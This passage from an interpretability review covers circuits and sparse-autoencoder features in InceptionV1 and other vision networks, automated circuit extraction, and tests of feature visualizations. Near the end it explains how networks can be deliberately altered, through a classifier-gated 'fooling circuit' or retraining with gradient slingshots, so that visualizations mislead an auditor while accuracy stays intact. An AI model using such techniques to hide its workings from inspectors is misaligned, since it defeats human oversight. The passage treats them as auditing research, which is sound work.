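The learned features can take the place of channels in a circuit. The glossary of *Zoom In* already gives a formula for the weight between two directions, long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on InceptionV1. One way to apply it is to use the direction d_i for the earlier feature and the direction e_j, which computes the activation, for the later one:

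weight(i → j) = Σ e_j(k) · W(k, c) · d_i(c)

Each offset has its own sum over the input channels c and the output channels k. W is the network's own weight between c and k, and the autoencoders provide only the directions.

This helps in the earlier example of dogs and cars, where the car's direction is (1, 1) and the dogs' are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Later channel | Weight from A | Weight from B | From long-snouted dog | From short-snouted dog | From car |
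|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-snouted dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A diagram of the channels would show two dog channels exciting a car detector, which makes little sense. In terms of features, cars have the strongest connection to the car detector and no net connection to the dog detector. Dogs still have a weight of 1 to the car detector, but the detector's constant of −1 cancels it. So even with perfect features, some weights can mislead a reader who ignores the rest of the calculation.

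With five features on each side, the formula gives a separate number for each of the 25 connections. Researchers have built on this idea by automatically extracting circuits made of sparse features. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two layers, so it is approximate in the same way as expanded weights.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton returned to the circuits team's original network and trained sparse autoencoders on its first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. The autoencoders had between twice as many features as the layer had channels, in conv2d0, and eight times as many, in mixed3a and mixed3b. Each was trained on 5 billion activations. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet picture, favoring those with strong activations because most positions show little more than background.

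In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5 × 5 branch, which contains the curve detectors. That branch has 96 channels, so the autoencoder had 768 features. Gorton then repeated the circuits team's test with drawn curves of different radii and orientations. Some features closely matched the curve channels the team had found. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those channels. The study shows some of the new detectors but does not give a total.

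These results suggest that the gaps in the original family came from looking at one channel at a time. InceptionV1 responds to curves at the missing orientations but represents them with combinations of channels. The evidence is fairly strong because the drawings allow a direct comparison with the known detectors, and because the autoencoder was not trained to detect curves.

Gorton also found several channels that split into cleaner features:

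- The channel mixed3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector with the same orientation.
- The circuits team had been unable to classify conv2d1:44. It contributed to features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex edge patterns.
- The channel mixed3b:359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both.

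Gorton suspected that the third feature, the double-curve one, was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties (λ). As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of each single-curve feature rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the result depends on λ, and the training doesn't determine which value gives the features that InceptionV1 itself uses.

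Gorton describes the study as a very early report and gives examples, not a systematic survey, so we can't tell from it what proportion of polysemantic channels split so neatly. Gorton had also expected each feature to stay within one branch of a layer, but a later appendix corrects this. An autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found no feature that lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch. The most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there, although curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The original features are still valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch must miss any part of a feature that lies in the others.

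### Animal features in later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK autoencoder on each of the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which include those of the car circuit. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has channels, so the one for mixed4c has 8,192 features for 512 channels. At most 32 features are active at once. Bozoukov chose TopK partly to avoid "dead" features, which rarely or never activate and are a common problem with large autoencoders.

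One of Bozoukov's examples resembles the dog-head circuit. Features in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right both feed a single feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dog legs. This suggests that sparse features, like the channels selected in 2020, can combine left-facing and right-facing detectors into one.

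The example is still weak evidence. Bozoukov gives two different descriptions of the feature in mixed4c, as a detector for animal faces and as a detector for animals near the bottom of the picture, so its role in the circuit is uncertain. Bozoukov also doesn't report inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing features, which is the most distinctive part of the dog-head circuit.

More broadly, the paper finds that most features in the 5 × 5 branches relate to animals. Those in mixed4b tend to respond to a particular pose or position, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Bozoukov supports this with examples rather than a full catalogue.

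Sparse features do not always have a single clear meaning. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to distinguish types of aircraft, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its last feature layer. Only some of the autoencoder's features were interpretable, and some were still polysemantic.

### Features that change with the random seed

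If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network really uses, training it again should give the same result. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on several large vision models. They trained each autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then paired each feature in one run with a feature in another so as to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible:

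stability = average over pairs of cos(d_i, d′_i)

where d_i and d′_i are the directions of the two partners. A score of 1 means that the two runs found identical directions. For TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer, the score was about 0.5. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect.

Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features return and half are new. The average alone cannot show that, because it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner 60 degrees away. They also report that in one run, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had a best match of only 0.58 in another run. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore change the explanation of why the model recognised a rabbit, even though the model had stayed the same.

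They propose to restrict each direction to a weighted average, with no negative weights, of activations from real pictures. This made the results about as stable as those of older methods such as variants of NMF. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from the average, also matched the reconstruction accuracy of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The restriction is sensible because it rules out directions far from anything the model produces. But a stable method could still return the same wrong features every time.

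The problem also affects language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of features were shared across random seeds in an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. They conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those trained with a penalty on activity. If this also holds for image networks, Bozoukov's features are more likely to depend on the seed than Gorton's. Neither Bozoukov nor Gorton reports repeating the training with a different seed.

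Feature stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would reappear in other runs, so researchers may be able to identify unstable features without repeating the training many times.

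Features that change between runs may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they reflected structure that appeared in every run and that each autoencoder divided up differently.

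Curve detectors show how this could happen in an image network. Orientation varies continuously, and Gorton mentions evidence that the curve features form a continuous surface. Suppose a curve's direction in the layer traces a circle as the curve rotates. One autoencoder might place four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the circle, and another might place them at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Each feature's best match in the other run would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both sets cover the same circle. A larger autoencoder might place twenty features on it. If the directions do form a circle, InceptionV1 has no fixed number of curve features to find, and a new detector in one of the original gaps is better understood as another point on the circle.

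## Extracting circuits automatically

Olah and his collaborators found their circuits by examining channels one at a time, which a person can do for only a few of the thousands in InceptionV1. Their diagrams also leave out most of a channel's inputs without showing how much of its response depended on them. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) makes this objection and proposes that a program choose the connections, followed by a measurement of how much of the response remains.

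### The search as an optimisation problem

Let f be the target, such as one channel's response or the logit of a class. We pick a set of pictures and look for a reduced set of weights that changes f as little as possible on them:

minimise Σ |f(θ; x) − f(θ̄; x)|, with at most κ non-zero weights in θ̄

The sum runs over the pictures x, θ is the network's original weights, and each entry of θ̄ must be either the original weight or zero. This condition rules out retraining. Without it, the program could build a new small network that does the same job, and we would learn little about the original from it. We can also fix the largest acceptable error and look for the smallest circuit.

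No program can try every combination. One of Hamblin and colleagues' examples keeps 13 connections out of 12,864, and there are about 4 × 10^43 ways to choose them. Practical methods therefore score each part separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. This is sure to give the best circuit only if the effects of the parts add up. If two floppy-ear channels duplicate each other, as in the earlier example of saturation, both may score near zero and the program may discard them.

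### Pruning around a single channel

Hamblin and colleagues prune kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel, so it corresponds to one edge in a circuit diagram. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target channel and run the pictures through the network.
2. For each kernel that leads to the target, record its contribution a at every position, before the layer adds in the other kernels' contributions. Multiply a by the gradient of the target, take the absolute value, and average over positions. Sum this over all the pictures.
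3. Keep the κ kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Run the pictures through the pruned network and correlate the target's new responses with the old ones.

Taking the absolute value prevents contributions at different positions from cancelling, as they did for the grass channel in the Labrador example. It also makes inhibitory kernels as likely to be kept as excitatory ones.

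They tested this on 60 randomly chosen channels in each of AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV1 and ResNet18, using 2,000 ImageNet images. The circuits kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels leading to the channel. Two other gradient-based scores worked about as well, including one recalculated after each stage of pruning. All three beat choosing kernels by the size of their weights, which is further evidence that large weights are a poor guide to which kernels belong in a circuit.

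Hamblin and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. With half of the kernels removed, the responses of all 896 channels in its last three convolutional layers still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. In smaller circuits, some channels kept their responses with only 0.1% of the kernels, while others deteriorated quickly.

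Correlation is a lenient measure, since a circuit that always gave a tenth of the original response would have a correlation of 1. This doesn't matter if we want to know which pictures excite the channel, but the next layer receives the response itself, and a tenth of it could have a very different effect. Hamblin and colleagues also measured the correlation on the pictures they had used to score the kernels, which probably makes the circuits look slightly better than they are.

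The circuit with 13 kernels belongs to conv3:56, a channel in AlexNet. Its responses were highly correlated with those of the original channel, and it is small enough to draw in full, back to the pixels. The thickest edges suggest that the channel mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its patch. The feature visualization of the original channel looks far more complicated. Pruning can therefore simplify the label of a channel as well as its wiring, though a correlation over 2,000 pictures might hardly change if the original channel also responded strongly to something else in a few of them.

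### One channel, several circuits

Since the scores depend on the pictures, different pictures can give different circuits for the same channel. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study a polysemantic channel in AlexNet that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one circuit from each kind of picture. As they pruned further, each circuit kept its response to its own pictures longer than its response to the others. This is evidence against the channel detecting a hidden property that both kinds of picture share, since a circuit extracted from terriers should then also preserve the response to cylinders. The two circuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer and diverged after that.

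They then split the same pictures into two random halves, each with both terriers and cylinders. The circuits from these halves were nearly the same, so the earlier difference didn't come just from using fewer pictures. This is good evidence that the channel combines two separate computations. PURE later split channels by a similar principle but used only the layer below, whereas pruning traces the difference through the whole network.

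A channel that seems to detect a single feature can also use separate circuits for different parts of that feature. AlexNet's conv4:53 responds to concentric circles, and Hamblin and colleagues tested it with quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and rotations. A circuit extracted for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at that rotation, but lost its response to other rotations. Circuits for two different rotations shared less than 10% of their kernels. Other circuits inhibited the channel in response to right-angled corners, which would help it distinguish circles from squares.

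Whole categories need much larger circuits. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method to the 1,000 output units of AlexNet. They pruned each unit's circuit until its accuracy fell below a threshold, and adjusted the output's bias because pruning can shift all the responses up or down. On new pictures, accuracy averaged 47.5% with the circuits, compared with 52.3% for the intact network. Both figures subtract false alarms, so a circuit could not score well by always choosing its own category. The average sparsity was 45.3%, which leaves roughly half the network in each circuit. Most pairs of circuits overlapped heavily. Circuits of this size are useful for measuring how much two categories share, but they are too large to read as diagrams.

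### Following a concept from layer to layer

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a concept instead of a channel. The user supplies some pictures of it, chooses a few consecutive layers and decides how many channels, k, to keep in each. For a channel m in one layer and a channel n in the next, the score is

score(m, n) = average over pictures of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m

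where ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of channel n's response. This is activation times gradient applied between neighbouring layers.

The program first picks the k channels in the earliest layer that have the highest total score with the whole next layer. It then moves forward, choosing the k channels in each layer that have the highest total score with those it has just chosen. Finally, it sweeps back and forth, choosing again in each layer, until the selection stops changing.

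In this invented example, it keeps two channels in the first layer and one in the second:

| First layer | Score with car | Score with lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 0 |
| Window | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 2.5 |

The totals are 3, 2 and 2.5, so the program begins with wheel and grass. Their scores with car add up to 3 and those with lawn to 2.5, so it picks car. On the way back, window replaces grass, which has no connection to car. But the sweeps don't always fix a bad start. If grass had a score of 4 with lawn, the program would pick lawn and keep it, even though the wheel, window and car channels have a higher total.

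Rajaram and colleagues tried this on InceptionV1 with 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. They kept five channels in each of mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. These included all four channels of the car circuit in *Zoom In*: the three in mixed4b for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the car detector in mixed4c. Five channels chosen at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three about once in 2 million attempts. The other channels they kept also responded to cars, so the hand-drawn circuit in *Zoom In* was correct but incomplete.

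A better comparison than chance is to pick the channels most active on car photographs, which would probably include some of the same ones. Rajaram and colleagues made this comparison on a version of InceptionV1 they had retrained to recognise pairs of objects, such as a tabby cat next to pyjamas. Removing the channels their method chose for one object harmed recognition of pairs containing that object more than removing the most active channels did. Removing the channels with the largest weights had almost no effect. These results show that the chosen channels matter, but they don't show how well the network would do with those channels alone.

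Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is the fixed number of channels per layer, k, since a concept might need two channels in one layer and forty in another. But circuits with slightly different values of k contained nearly the same channels, except when k was very small.

### Many circuits from one photograph

A photograph of a scoreboard may also show sky, flags and a clock. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts a separate circuit for each of these concepts, without the user having to name them. The method starts with every channel whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% of its activations across the dataset, and builds a circuit forward from each.

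To extend a circuit from a channel, the program sets the channel to zero and measures how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. It counts any rise as zero and divides each fall by the total. It keeps a connection if the fall is unusually large compared with the others and the two channels share enough of the pictures that activate them most. For example, if 15 of the source channel's top 50 pictures are also among the target's top 50, the overlap is 0.3, which is enough if it is above the layer's average. The program repeats this from each new channel until it finds no more connections.

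The scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet50. To test such circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the channels in them and recorded the average logit over 100 photographs:

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | As many random channels removed | As many channels outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
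| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In three vision transformers, removing the circuits reduced the average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while removing random units reduced it only to 72.8%.

The channels clearly matter, but the comparison favours the circuits. Each circuit starts at a channel that is exceptionally active on the photograph, and zeroing a very active channel changes more than zeroing a quiet one. Removing equally active channels from outside the circuits would be a fairer control. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet50, ranking connections by Rajaram and colleagues' method gave slightly better results than ranking them by the size of the fall. The newer method has the advantage of separating the concepts in a picture.

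The rule about shared pictures makes circuits easier to read, because the concept changes gradually from one channel to the next. In a circuit for a peacock, broad blue tones became blue scales and then decorative blue objects. But the rule may also exclude some of the most interesting steps, in which a network combines different concepts into a new one. For example, a channel for fine texture and a detector for the boundary between fine and smooth texture could have quite different top pictures.

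### Attribution patching

Kwon and colleagues need a separate computation for each channel they switch off. Language-model researchers had already run into the same problem with activation patching, a form of resampling ablation. This method uses two inputs that differ in one important way, such as a photograph of a zebra and a copy with the zebra painted out. The researcher runs the network on the copy, replaces one activation with its value from the original photograph, and measures how far the zebra logit moves back toward its original value.

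Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these separate experiments with a linear estimate:

estimated change = Σ (a_original − a_copy) · ∂m/∂a

Here m is the quantity of interest, such as the zebra logit, and the gradient comes from the run on the copy. One forward pass on each picture and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every activation in the network. Activation times gradient is the special case in which the replacement value is zero and the gradient comes from the original photograph.

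A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. Patching the 528 channels of mixed4d separately would take 528 forward passes, or about 130 times as long. Patching its 103,488 activations separately would take about 26,000 times as long. Nanda estimates a similar speedup, about 30,000-fold, for the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

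The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the slope stays constant. In the earlier example, max(0, a − 1) with a = 3, the slope exaggerated the effect of setting a to 0. Patching in the opposite direction, from 0 to 3, raises the output from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0. The same activation can therefore look irrelevant or too important, depending on which run is used to compute the gradient.

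Nanda found the estimates decent for small parts of a language model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as everything the model has stored about a token. Nanda recommends using the estimates to find promising parts and then patching those properly. This catches parts that scored too high but not those that wrongly scored zero, because nobody would check them. Nanda considers such misses the more serious error.

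### Circuits without channels

A vision transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each image patch. Attention heads move information between patches, and a small network called an MLP processes each patch on its own. Individual units in these models are often hard to interpret, so researchers have used other parts instead of channels.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses whole attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. Because every component adds its output to the stream, an edge can represent what one component contributes to the input of a later one. The paper's method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC, an algorithm for language models that tests edges one after another. For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 photographs and copies of them with the object painted out. To test an edge, it replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from the copy. If the class's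 logit hardly changes, it deletes the edge before testing the next one.

The circuits for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, had nearly perfect accuracy on their own classes with fewer than 10% of the edges. As in the black widow test, accuracy on a single class is weak evidence, and the comparison between methods is more informative. Attribution patching applied to edges did little better than deleting edges at random. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does, helped considerably but still needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD. Testing each edge directly is slow, but the faster gradient approximations did not match it here.

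When Żukowska and colleagues extracted the circuit for a class twice, using different pictures each time, the two versions shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, which may have several routes to the same answer. If so, an extracted circuit is one of several adequate explanations, and the model may still use edges that the circuit leaves out.

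Others have made attribution patching work better by changing both the units and the gradient. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which traced a curve feature back to colour contrasts, uses features from sparse autoencoders as its nodes. It picks the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the input. The score for an edge from u to d is

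importance = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The study evaluated faithfulness as the share of the class's score that a circuit restores, averaged over circuits of different sizes. With the ordinary gradient this was 74.2% for a standard vision transformer, 64.1% for DINOv2 and 52.2% for CLIP. With a correction for noise in the gradient, it rose to 94.1%, 85.1% and 82.3%. Circuits made of single units reached only 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4% with the same correction. Both changes therefore seem to matter, and the poor results of the shortcut in *Seeing Through Circuits* don't rule it out for all kinds of circuit.

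### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, using a small number of active features at a time:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

The symbols have the same meaning as in a sparse autoencoder, except that d_i is now what a feature adds to the stream. The features can therefore replace the layer's computation. To build an attribution graph for a picture, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models (2026)* explains, they usually hold the remaining non-linear steps, including the attention pattern, at their values for that input. Each contribution is then an activation times a fixed weight. For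 example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a later feature contributes 0.8. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one patch and not another.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such graphs to study how CLIP recognises an abstract idea, such as anger, in an icon. They trained transcoders with 49,152 features for each layer and traced circuits for 3,000 icons. To measure each feature's importance, they passed a credit of 1 backwards from the output, dividing it at each step in proportion to the positive contributions. If two features contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

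Features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit at every depth, but the share for features representing objects and abstract ideas grew with depth. An icon for "angry" might activate features for pinkish colours, then for fire and a face, before the model represents anger. Icons that spelled out the word instead activated simple visual features and then features for text. DINOv2 showed the same broad trend with depth, but its path through text features was much weaker.

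Ding and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the output. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the credit cut the probability of the right answer roughly sevenfold, while adding it to matched random features had far less effect. The circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, but adding back 3% to 4% of the active features outside it nearly restored the original logit.

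The labels are less certain than the effects. A language model listed the things visible in each icon, and a feature could receive only labels from that icon's list. A feature in a circuit for a burning face would get a label such as "fire" or "face" even if it usually responds to something else. Each transcoder also keeps up to 1,024 features active to predict an output of 768 numbers, so its description of the model's computation doesn't have to be short. Ding and colleagues trained the transcoders on photographs, which look quite different from icons.

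Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to models that generate pictures. *DifFRACT (2026)* used attribution graphs to choose which features to edit when correcting a model's colour preferences. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this worked more often than choosing features that were active together, and it destroyed fewer of the objects, though still about a third of them.

### Compared with circuits found by hand

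The car circuit is the only circuit found by hand in InceptionV1 that any of these studies reports recovering; none reports recovering the curve circuit or the high-low frequency circuit. The closest results are the arcs in AlexNet's circle detector and the curve feature in a vision transformer, but both come from other networks, so nobody can compare them weight by weight with the InceptionV1 circuits.

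The two missing circuits would be a much harder test than the car circuit, because their structure is known in detail. A program that extracted a circuit for mixed3b:379 should keep excitation from early curves at the same orientation and inhibition from curves at the opposite orientation. Its circuits for the other nine curve channels should be roughly rotated copies of this one.

Several of the methods would probably fail this test because they ignore inhibition. Rajaram and colleagues select the highest positive scores, Kwon and colleagues count negative effects as zero, and Ding and colleagues trace only positive contributions. Without negative weights, a high-low frequency detector would also respond to uniform texture, and the detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads would no longer inhibit each other. Pruning by absolute scores avoids this problem and seems the best candidate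 for the test.

Even after a perfect extraction, a person would still have a good deal to interpret. After a program reduced conv3:56 to 13 kernels, Hamblin and colleagues used the feature visualizations and the thickest edges to work out that the channel detects a magenta dot. A circuit of attention heads takes more work to interpret, because the graph shows which heads are connected but not what information passes between them. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

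The circuits team, working by hand, made the curve circuit understandable by noticing its rotational symmetry. A pruning program would instead shorten the list of weights for each of the ten channels. It would return ten separate circuits, and someone would still have to notice that they are the same circuit rotated.

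## Testing whether feature visualizations describe a channel correctly

A circuit diagram needs labels as well as weights, whether a person or a program picked its channels. The labels usually come from feature visualizations and dataset examples. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.8 to a car detector, and its feature visualization looks like a wheel. The diagram suggests that the network recognises cars partly by their wheels. If the channel responds to any dark, shiny surface in photographs, that explanation is false even though the weight is correct. Ablation might not reveal the mistake, because removing the channel could lower the car score under either label.

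### What optimisation shows about causes

The argument for feature visualization in the circuits work is that it separates what activates a channel from what only appears alongside it. Dog eyes and dog faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so dataset examples may not show which of them a channel needs. If an image optimised to activate the channel has eyes but no face, then eyes are enough to activate it.

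This is a good argument that the pattern in the image can activate the channel, but it doesn't show whether the same pattern activates the channel in photographs. Suppose a channel computes max(f, 10 · s), where f is the amount of fur in a patch, s is the amount of some texture that never appears in photographs, and both range from 0 to 1. Optimisation would fill the image with the texture and reach an activation of 10. The texture does cause that activation, but s is always 0 in photographs, so there the channel detects only fur.

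The usual penalties and random shifts make such an extreme case less likely, but they also affect what appears in the image. An image that maximizes a channel's activation shows little about patterns that activate the channel to, for example, 70% of that maximum.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

One way to test a label is to check whether it helps people predict what the channel will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for channels throughout InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, to make the task as easy as possible. The 18 images were either all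 optimised or all photographs in each trial, and each participant did trials of both kinds.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The advantage of photographs is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

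People familiar with these networks did no better than others. Participants did only slightly better on channels picked for their readable visualizations than on random ones, and the difference could be chance. This partly addresses the suspicion that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

The test images were photographs, so the comparison may seem to favour photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how channels behave on natural inputs, which is right for most claims about circuits. But people can also match photographs without knowing what the channel detects. If all nine references show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog on grass even if they can't tell whether the channel responds to the dog, its fur or the grass. The experiment therefore shows that optimised images carry useful information, but it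 doesn't test whether they isolate what makes a channel respond, which is their supposed advantage.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that advantage directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with a patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dog eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

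The study recruited 323 people online and gave each group a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66% to 67% |

Optimised images raised scores only from 60% to about 67%, with no significant advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was less covered gave about 63%, without any information about the channel.

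This is strong evidence against the claim that people gain a special causal understanding from these images. It is weaker evidence about the images themselves, because people may fail to use information the images contain. The intervention was also crude, since each 90-by-90-pixel patch covered about 16% of a picture at InceptionV1's input size and could hide an eye together with most of a face. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Results varied greatly between channels, and for most channels participants performed close to or just above chance.

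### Larger and newer networks

All of this work was on InceptionV1, which may be unusually easy to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each unit.

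People averaged about 80% across the networks when given photographs as references, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network where the study compared them. Optimised images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still much better.

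The methods for making optimised images had mostly been tuned on InceptionV1, which could disadvantage other networks. To reduce this bias, the researchers adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the reward for variety separately for each unit. They could not revisit every other choice, so some of the difference between networks may still come from the method.

The most worrying result came from a slightly harder version of the task. For two ResNet-50s, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimised images. A label that works only for the most extreme responses is a poor basis for describing a circuit, since later layers also receive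 the weaker ones.

### Networks altered to mislead

These experiments all used ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also deliberately altered networks to test whether a visualization could be completely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs.

Their first alteration added a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Let F be the output for feathers and D the output for doughnuts. A small added classifier gives E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image produced by optimisation. For a very large constant k, the added units in effect compute

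B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the new unit responds to feathers. During optimisation, C is zero and A equals D, so the gradient leads to a picture of a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because an optimised image is recognisably artificial at every step, starting from the initial noise.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to swap the visualizations of all the outputs in the last layer. InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

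Another alteration, which needed no classifier, added units to a ResNet-50 that stayed at zero on every photograph but responded to the much larger activations that optimisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. This also shows that an image can depend on computations that photographs never trigger when it activates a channel far more strongly than any photograph does.

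An inspector could notice the extra parts in both networks. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) avoids this by retraining the existing weights. The training rewards the false visualization and penalizes changes to the network's internal activations.

Such attacks matter to an outside auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide, but they do not show that ordinary training produces misleading visualizations.

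### The path of an optimised image through InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of the same problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each class output and ran it through the network along with photographs. If the image explains how the network recognises cats, they argued, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured the rank correlation r between the activations of two images in each layer, and rescaled it. In effect,

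similarity = (r for visualization and photograph − r for different classes) / (r for same class − r for different classes)

A score of 1 means a visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar than photographs of another class. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.35 between a cat photograph and the cat visualization, the score is 0.25.

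The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes these visualizations and natural images along largely different paths, and that the visualizations therefore do not explain how it processes natural images.

The result is a reason for caution about ordinary networks, but the conclusion seems too strong. A photograph of a cat usually contains a room or a garden, and most of the activations it causes have little to do with the cat. A clean drawing of a cat might also score poorly, even if the network recognised it by the same ears and whiskers. Comparing only the activations that contribute to the cat logit would be more informative.

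The test also covers class outputs, which depend on every layer of the network. A curve channel in mixed3b has far fewer layers below it, so the result may not apply to its visualization.

### What an extreme image can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* also asks whether visualizations would let us predict a unit's activation on a new image even if optimisation always found the true maximum. It assumes we know the images that give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of both.

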